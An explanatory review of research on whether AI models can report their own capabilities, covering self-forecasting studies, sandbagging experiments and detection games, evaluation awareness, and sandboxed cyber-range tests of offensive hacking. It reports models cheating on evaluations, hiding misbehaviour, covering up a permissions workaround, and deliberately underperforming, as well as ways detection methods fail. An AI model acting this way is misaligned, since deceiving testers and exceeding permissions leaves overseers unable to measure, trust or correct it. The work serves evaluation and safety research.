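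The researchers then asked the same question, with the same information, about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has privileged access, it should do better when the question is about itself. They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves, and other models' measured results, predicted the results of the model in question. The table gives the scores for the capability evaluation alone and the average over all nine evaluations.

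| Basis of the forecast | Capability | All nine |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the test; model asked about itself | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Description of the test; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions; model asked about itself | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions; average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.62 | 0.35 |
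| Other models' measured results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

When the models saw only a description of the test, their forecasts of their own behaviour were almost worthless. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models then did about as well when asked to forecast the behaviour of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour, and found a fit of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The strongest models did no better at this than the small ones, although the margin of error allows for a slight advantage.

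Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, made better forecasts from the models' past results than the models themselves did, scoring 0.28 to their 0.19.

Models reliably gave more flattering forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they forecast rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. They also forecast higher scores for themselves on the capability evaluation, which fits the overconfidence seen in programming experiments.

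The capability result needs careful reading, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation was specific to one model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where *r* is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise in the measurements. If *r* were 0.88 and *c* were 0.90, for instance, the share would be about 0.04, which is roughly what they found for capability. With so little to know that was peculiar to each model, a tie between self-forecasts and general forecasts was almost inevitable. It tells a developer that other models' results are an excellent guide to which exam subjects a new model will find hard, but not whether the model would recognize an unusual ability of its own.

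Two evaluations of AI agents working under set policies are more informative, because the model-specific share reached about 0.97 in them. Models scored only 0.11 and 0.22 when forecasting their own behaviour from the test questions. Their forecasts about AI agents in general scored lower, at −0.09 and 0.02, but other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour as well as its own forecasts did. The tasks take many steps and the models saw only the opening, so the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction.

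### Weak self-reports without an outside forecaster

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested how well models could predict which words they would associate with a given word, whether they would answer a request, and how hard they would find each of four exam questions. The researchers put the score for guessing at 50% on every test. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on word associations, at 63%. Larger models ordered about 70% of question pairs correctly by difficulty, and smaller models about 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models on ordinary tests, averaged 50% across the three tasks.

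Some of these failures may be failures to follow instructions, since a reply in the wrong format counted as a mistake. Even the better results don't demonstrate self-knowledge, because Ezra and colleagues scored the models against chance rather than against a second model. A model that orders 70% of the pairs correctly may be relying only on general facts about difficulty, such as that abstract algebra is harder than school geography.

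Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model a 300-item questionnaire 30 times, covering traits such as caution and long-windedness, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual replies. Across models, the correlation between self-reported and rated traits averaged only 0.09, and for caution it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for long-windedness, though with 25 models even that could be chance.

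A model might misjudge these matters of style and still be right about how well it programs. But a model shows its caution in almost every conversation, and if training doesn't teach it how cautious it is, there is little reason to expect it to learn about an ability it has never used.

### Predicting its own success

Researchers can also compare how well models A and B predict whether A will answer a question correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalized Correctness Models*, with Llama 3 70B as A and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B as B, on a large collection of exam questions. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same, which makes this tie weaker evidence than it looks.

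When the forecasters could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. Records from other models also helped a small model judge Llama 3.1 8B's answers. It was 82.0% accurate when trained on the records of eight models and 79.2% accurate when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's record alone.

Earlier evidence leaned the other way. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar comparison on older models, and Binder and colleagues describe the outcome as mixed but generally positive. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So if B can predict its own success well, it will usually be right about A too, and any private knowledge A has will hardly affect the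 totals.

To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues focused on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity as it read the question or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. Where the models' results differed, it gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

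This suggests a small amount of privileged access, probably to whether the model has memorized a fact. The result is less encouraging for hacking, which requires memorized facts but also a lot of reasoning, as mathematics does. The classifiers also read the models' internals directly, and those internals may contain a signal that a model can't put into words.

A model can apparently at least act on a signal about its own abilities. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Their choices correlated with whether they had answered correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was never above 0.32, and visible cues such as question length may explain part of it.

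### Which results really conflict

Several of these findings look contradictory only because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. Llama predicted one feature of one short answer. The gambling model reported one strong habit it had just acquired in training. Blandfort and Pawar asked how ordinary tendencies vary across situations, and Contreras asked how models compare with one another. A model could easily report a newly trained preference for gambling but be unable to identify the subjects on which it gives in to pressure.

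The main disagreement is over whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were slightly more helpful in predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 family, the measured benefit was 34.2% with a model's own explanations and 31.2% with other models'. But the outside explainers all came from different families, so Song and colleagues' objection that a closely related model might do equally well applies here too. Where a model has an advantage, it is usually small, and the large one in the letter-predicting contest required special training and vanished on longer answers.

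### Why untested abilities are the hardest case

For exam subjects, the best guide to a model's results was how other models had done. There is no such guide for a dangerous ability that no model has tried. Even when other models have tried, their results can mislead, because if a new model is the first to succeed, every earlier record shows failure. The high correlation of 0.83 doesn't show that earlier results would predict a first success. It reflects only which subjects are harder, and would be the same if a new model scored 20 points higher than expected in every subject. In these cases, a developer would especially want the model to know something about itself that the records don't contain, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

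A model can't test itself on a task before answering unless the task is short and it has room to write out its working. In that case it can solve the problem first and then report that it can, which is why Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in some of their forecasting experiments. But an attack on a network may take hundreds of commands, each depending on how another machine responded to the last. To rehearse the attack, the model would have to predict those responses too.

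Experiments support part of this argument. Binder and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that a model predicts itself by internally producing its next word and then working out a feature of that word. This would explain why it succeeds with "Fuji" and fails with a film review. The interim report *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* came closer to testing such a mechanism, in a game where models were told that their earlier answer to a question was wrong and had to answer again without seeing it. A model that could work out what it would have said could avoid repeating it. Several models changed their answers more often than when told that the earlier answer had been lost, but the report concludes that, with one exception, they may have been using some other strategy.

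Another reason is that the text about AI in a model's training data mostly describes earlier models, because people can't write about how a model performs until it exists. The model may therefore underestimate its abilities where it has surpassed those models. Blandfort and Pawar similarly argue that models' descriptions of themselves come from text about AI assistants. They found that the descriptions suited other models almost equally well, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it by varying the training text.

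A developer could try to fix the problem by training the model on its own test results. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with four models. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their forecasts partly described the models as they were before training. The gains also did not carry over broadly to other evaluations, so this training would probably be little help in predicting an untested ability.

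Finally, a model's ability depends on tools and budgets that it may not know about. Suppose a model correctly judges that it has a 5% chance of breaking into a system in one attempt. If a user lets it try 50 times and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. But a report of "I would probably fail" could still be badly wrong, even though the model judged its skill correctly.

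Trivial details of a prompt can affect a model's performance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, report that Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers when two variables were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". After training on thousands of such experiments, models predicted the effects of changes to their prompts much better, including on prompts from a new source. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that this improvement comes from privileged access.

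Experiments have shown that a model's performance shifts with conditions, but the idea that models misjudge their untested abilities because they don't know their tools and budget is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it with little effort on harmless tasks. They could ask a model to forecast its success rate with one attempt and with fifty, then run both and see whether the forecast rises by as much as the actual success rate.

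## Why a model's report may be false even when it knows

A model that can judge its own ability may still report it falsely. Suppose testers ask a model whether it could write a worm that spreads through company networks, and it could. It might sandbag, saying "no" because a "yes" would lead the developer to restrict it. It might say "I can't help with that" because training taught it to refuse such requests, and the testers might mistake the refusal for inability. It might say "no" in a test but "yes" to a customer, because it recognizes the test. A model might also overclaim, reporting that a worm it wrote works after seeing it fail.

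The evidence for these causes is uneven. In many experiments, researchers caused the false answers by training a model to underperform, telling it to, or giving it a reason to. Such experiments can show that a model is able to mislead its testers, and they help researchers test ways to catch it. They provide little evidence about how often models mislead people when researchers haven't set them up to do so.

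### Sandbagging

The simplest way to make a model sandbag is to instruct it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment that measured models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then told the models to hit particular target scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible, which is unsurprising because the instruction was to underperform. Whoever controls a model's instructions can therefore lower its scores.

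Other researchers give the model a reason to underperform instead of ordering it to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 work in which leading models underperformed when their prompts led them to believe that they would be shut down or have some of their knowledge removed if they showed high ability.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. Testers give the model harmless data-analysis questions, but tell it that any model able to answer them could also falsify research results. They also tell it that it has answered 10 correctly so far, and that models with more than 10 correct answers undergo a procedure that removes their capacity for sabotage and significantly damages their abilities. Because the questions are harmless, testers could compare the model's scores with and without this story. A drop would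 show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it has done so on any real test of dangerous abilities. A good score would be weak evidence that it won't sandbag, because a model that disbelieves the story has no reason to underperform.

Researchers can also train a model to underperform. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They wanted to know when further training can bring out abilities that simple prompting often misses. The password lets researchers prove that the ability is there, which they can't do with a model they only suspect of hiding something. This makes password-locked models useful for testing detection methods, but the models may underperform out of trained habit, without any plan.

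### Why a chosen low score is hard to hit

Faking moderate ability is harder for a model than faking none. It can score zero by answering every question wrong, but to score 40 out of 100 it needs an accurate estimate of how many questions it would get right if it tried.

Suppose the model believes it succeeds 80% of the time. It tries on 50 questions and deliberately fails the other 50, expecting to get 50 × 0.8 = 40 right. Its true success rate is 50%, so it gets 50 × 0.5 = 25. If the model is equally likely to succeed on every question, then

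actual score = target × (true success rate / believed success rate)

and an overconfident model lands below its target on average. Luck would usually move the result by only a few points, which is too little to make up the missing 15.

In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion to their programming experiments, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) calculated what real models would score if they sandbagged using the probabilities they had stated for short Python tasks. They imagined a regulation that restricted any model scoring above GPT-4.1, which gave the models a reason to aim for GPT-4.1's score, and an alarm that went off if a model scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model tested on these tasks. Every model would have fallen far enough below its target to set off the alarm. Claude Opus 4, for example, would have scored significantly worse than GPT-4o-mini. When each model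 aimed for 70% of its own true score instead, newer Claude models missed the target by less than older ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no trend.

Barkan and colleagues infer that sandbagging by current models would be easy to detect. This inference is plausible for programming but depends on several assumptions.

Most importantly, the testers must know roughly what the model ought to score. If a model that could have scored 50 out of 100 aims for 40 and gets 25, the testers see just the 25. That score looks odd only when compared with something else, such as a 35 from a model known to be weaker. Programming tests offer plenty of such comparisons. But for a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, all the previous scores might be close to zero, and 25 would look like progress.

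The calculation also assumes that the model acts on its stated probabilities. No model in the study sandbagged, and Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated numbers may not be the ones a model would use. A model with good information about its own overconfidence, or with human help, would miss its target by less. The calculation also requires the test to include questions that the model can't answer. If the model's true success rate is 100%, its high confidence is correct, and earlier work found that models could hit a target fairly accurately in that situation.

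On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, guessing would produce 25 correct answers out of 100 on average, so the model in the example would look ignorant rather than dishonest. Only a much lower score would reveal the dishonesty, since guessing produces 16 or fewer correct answers about one time in fifty. A test-taker who scores well below chance must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical psychologists, who use it to identify people faking an impairment.

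When told to underperform, the small models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% of the time. Testers could look for such lopsided answers even when the score seems ordinary. But this was a small model following an instruction, and a more capable model underperforming for its own reasons might behave differently.

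### Claiming success that the model did not earn

The best recent evidence that models overstate their success comes from an ordinary evaluation in which nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

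METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
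|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. The estimate of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

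Handing in an answer taken from hidden source code amounts to a false claim to have solved the task, but the model might still have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may therefore underestimate the model's ability, while counting them all as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this largely on evidence from outside its own test, namely other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress.

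Some of the model's deception was more direct. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, and OpenAI reported incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also describes that model covering up a workaround for its permissions and, in another case, its access to the correct answer to a task.

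These cases are stronger evidence than a model underperforming on request, but they don't give a general rate of overclaiming. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

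Most of the inflated forecasts in the programming experiments could be sincere errors. To show that a model is overclaiming, testers need evidence that it had the correct information, such as a record in which its program fails a test and the model then reports that the program passed.

### Modesty and refusal

A test score that counts refusals as failures does not distinguish unwillingness from inability. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and correctly answers 35 of the other 70, it scores 35%, even though it got half of the questions it tried right. We can't tell from either number how it would have done on the 30 it refused, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

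Developers try to avoid this problem by testing versions of a model that refuse less. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, without safeguards, for some of its dangerous-capability analyses. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

This solution may be incomplete. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training a model against explicit refusals could teach it to underperform quietly instead, and that trying to make a model forget a dangerous skill might only hide the skill. They did not test whether either happens by accident. They found that training against refusals brought out no extra ability in models they had deliberately trained to underperform. A tester therefore can't assume that a model is doing its best just because it has stopped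 refusing.

The evidence for trained modesty is even weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro badly underrated itself in Yin and colleagues' tests, and its developers may have trained it to sound humble, but it would have given the same answers if it were mistaken about its abilities.

Offering a model a bet could help show whether it reports low confidence out of politeness or because it expects to fail. A model that states a 25% chance of success only out of politeness should still accept a contract that rewards a correct answer and penalizes a wrong one, whereas a model that expects to fail should decline. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models' choices closely followed the percentages they had stated, which suggests the percentages were not just politeness. But those models were overconfident, so repeating the experiment in subjects where models underrate themselves would be more informative.

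### Answers that change under test

A model with evaluation awareness can recognize a test and could behave differently in one, in which case the testers' results wouldn't apply after release. This awareness doesn't by itself make a report false, since a model may answer the same way whether or not it recognizes the test, as a student may give the same answers in an exam as she would at home.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation without being induced to, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. This is evidence only that the model thought about the test, not that it hid any ability.

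The evidence that awareness lowers scores comes from models in artificial situations. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* used prompts designed to make models more conscious of being evaluated, and the models underperformed more. It found that 99.3% of the decisions to underperform were stated in the reasoning the models wrote before answering and caused the wrong answers. This is encouraging for testers who can read a model's reasoning. In programming tasks, however, the models sometimes wrote that they would underperform but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that having to write code that runs makes it harder for a model to carry out such an intention.

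A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic tried to measure this unstated awareness in Claude Mythos Preview from the model's internal activity, and also suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested. If a model behaves worse when testers suppress those patterns, its good behaviour probably depended in part on recognizing the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, either the awareness made no difference or the testers suppressed the wrong patterns.

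METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse problems too. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a standard evaluation before release can't settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

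### How well the checks have worked

Taylor and colleagues tested several checks in a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three were harmless, though some had odd behaviors designed to mislead. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained any of them.

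In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It judged only one model correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

Reading the answers and changing the prompts had worked fairly well in an easier practice game, but here these methods mostly misled the team. Some prompts unrelated to the task raised harmless models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers' scores. The team never found a principled way to tell which improvements were signs of sandbagging.

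Comparison with another model also misled the team. They had an honest reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one of the five suspects, Yew, was a copy of it with extra parts that only made it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and found its failures suspicious. This weakens the idea that undershooting would be easy to notice. Testers with the wrong expectations will miss some sandbaggers and accuse models that are simply weak.

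Reading internal activity was more promising. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The team trained them on examples in which a model had been told to be honest or dishonest, then checked whether the models looked dishonest during the tests. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. The harmless habits also set off false alarms. The probes failed altogether on Oak, the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team did discover this failure, because the probe's score did not rise when they told Oak to underperform.

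In the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It took a single correct solution to a task from each test, trained a model on it repeatedly, and measured how much the model improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking challenges, and lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

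A later analysis found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the gain from training included more than the ability Oak had been hiding, and testers can't use it to measure how much a model was holding back. Some harmless models also improved by about 10 points on ordinary tests. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this training is better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, which may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

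The method needs a correct solution to train on and a test to measure the improvement, however, and a developer may have neither for an untested capability that is too dangerous to try. Training on related tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but it was ineffective against selective sandbagging, which is what a model would be doing if it hid only its dangerous abilities.

Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbaggers, which underperform for reasons of their own, may be harder to unlock than password-locked models. But a model that reasons about its strategy in writing could be easier to catch, and the red team's training had removed that opportunity. Further training may not work either. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their biosecurity and AI research abilities. Research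 into how sandbagging works inside a model might improve the checks, but *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to train models that resist them.

### When a model helps to measure itself

Similar doubts arise when a model helps produce the measurements that people use to judge it. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to show the public what happens inside AI companies.

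The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to internal work records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By August, Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

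Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A model rating such work might, for example, treat another copy's confident summary of an experiment as proof that the copy had run the experiment properly. It could make this mistake without any bias in its own favor. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations monitor measurements such as the 26% figure.

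The index is easier to check than a claim about an untested worm because the work has already happened and left records. If a model made the ratings, people could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings. They should do this for both February and August. If the same model rated both months and was equally generous each time, the rise would still be informative even if the 26% was too high. If a newer model made the later ratings, some of the rise could come from the change of rater.

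The conflict would be more serious if a model helped repair the software used to test it. A fault in that software could change every result without anyone noticing, whereas a faulty rating affects only one piece of work. Developers could guard against this by having someone else review the changes and by retesting older models whose scores they already know.

Outside reviewers can examine the developer's judgment as well as the model's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are becoming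 harder to measure.

The public can check only part of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had full access to that evidence and still found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

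## How sandboxed tests measure offensive cyber capability

Testers who can't rely on a model's account of its hacking skills can give it a system to attack in a sandbox. If the sandbox is well sealed, the model can use all its hacking skills without hurting anyone. It could still hold back, but the testers would catch a false claim of success because they check for themselves whether it broke in.

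Testers can have the model attack a cyber range to see whether it can link many steps into an attack on a whole network. They can also give it an offline copy of real software, such as a web browser, to see whether it can break programs that people use.

### Running a range test

Testers begin by building a network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to adapt public capture-the-flag puzzles instead. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI switched to its own cyber ranges, which have a variety of operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

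A realistic network also contains machines that are no use to an attacker. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight company-like networks for *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, with 156 internal machines in total, and deliberately included services that were not vulnerable. Some networks also had honeypots, decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them.

Next, the testers set a goal and a starting point for the agent, which is a model connected to software that runs its commands and shows it the results. The goal has to be something the testers can check, such as retrieving a particular file. The starting point can change what the test measures, because an agent that begins inside the network with an employee's password doesn't have to break in.

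An agent's score also depends on the hints it gets. Liu and colleagues gave agents either the address of a web application alone, the address and a list of vulnerable pages, or both of these and the type of flaw on each page. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's coding tool Codex, completed 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints, so it could exploit many flaws that it didn't find on its own. For attacks that started inside a network, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

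The testers then switch off the cyber classifiers, which makes it more important to seal the range. However, AISI has run some tests with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one in which agents acted against real people and organizations.

The agent also needs a budget, usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For its range The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the agent's software condensed the earlier record during the run to keep such long runs going. To compare models, testers have to give them all the same budget, as Liu and colleagues did with a limit on the number of steps.

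An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the testers run it several times. They reset the network between runs because a later run could otherwise use access left over from an earlier one.

Finally, testers check the outcome. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, a separate program looks for evidence in the attacked systems that supports the agent's claim of success. An agent that reports taking over a server it never reached gets no credit. This check can still miss a shortcut, such as extracting a hidden answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's test. Testers therefore need a log of what the agent did as well as proof that it reached the goal.

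Testers can also use a cyber range to test a finished tool. If a model has written a worm, they can release it in a sealed copy of a company network and count the machines it reaches. This would show how the worm behaves among a few dozen machines, but not among thousands.

### The Last Ones

The best-known range of this kind is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a chain of 32 steps, from a first look around the network to a full takeover, that would take people an estimated 20 hours. The attacker's goal is to reach sensitive data in a protected internal database.

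In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

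The average number of steps is useful because long chains can hide a lot of ability. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps in a row, has the same chance *p* of completing each one, and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of finishing is

p³²

At *p* = 0.90 an agent finishes only about 3% of runs, so it would fail all ten about 70% of the time. At *p* = 0.963 it finishes 30% of runs, and at *p* = 0.984 it finishes 60%. A small improvement on each step could therefore turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so these are not estimates of Mythos Preview's reliability. But testers who recorded only whether a model finished would get very little warning before it started to succeed.

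AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The Last Ones range had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize an agent for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and began building harder ranges.

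### Zero Energy

The hardest of these so far is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

The company's Windows computers belong to three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, so that their passwords don't pass through ordinary office computers. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, staff log in through a single system, and the machines run automated protection software.

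The Last Ones had weaknesses that its designers put there, so they knew that an attacker could get through. Ranges that SpecterOps advertises in *Cyber Ranges for AI* also have known completion paths. Zero Energy's designers instead tried to leave no path, and the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Success on Zero Energy is therefore more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because there may be no way through.

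Each agent started on a computer with ordinary security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login. It succeeded only if it obtained the correct reusable credential for the main administrator account in the research group, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI told the agents the goal but gave no hints. It blocked internet access and monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test.

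Three OpenAI models tried it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

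AISI had spent five months on the range and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its specialists had built the network themselves and had tested AI models for years, but their forecast was wrong. They underestimated what AI models could do, whereas most of the models in the forecasting experiments overestimated their own abilities. Asking human experts is therefore no substitute for running the test either.

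The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) presents the results as evidence that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help, by finding routes that nobody had deliberately put there.

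That conclusion needs several qualifications, most of which AISI gives itself. The most awkward is that a misconfigured router in the range let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, when they should have had to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. They still had no login, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The results therefore show what these models could do from inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. The next version of Zero Energy will fix the fault and test both starting positions.

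The mistake affects the comparison between models less. If GPT-5.6 Sol began from the same position, it had the same advantage and still failed.

The company also had no security staff. Automated software protected its machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, which would have given a competent security team plenty of time to notice the intrusion. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade such a team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

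AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This could matter a good deal when the goal is to obtain a credential. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

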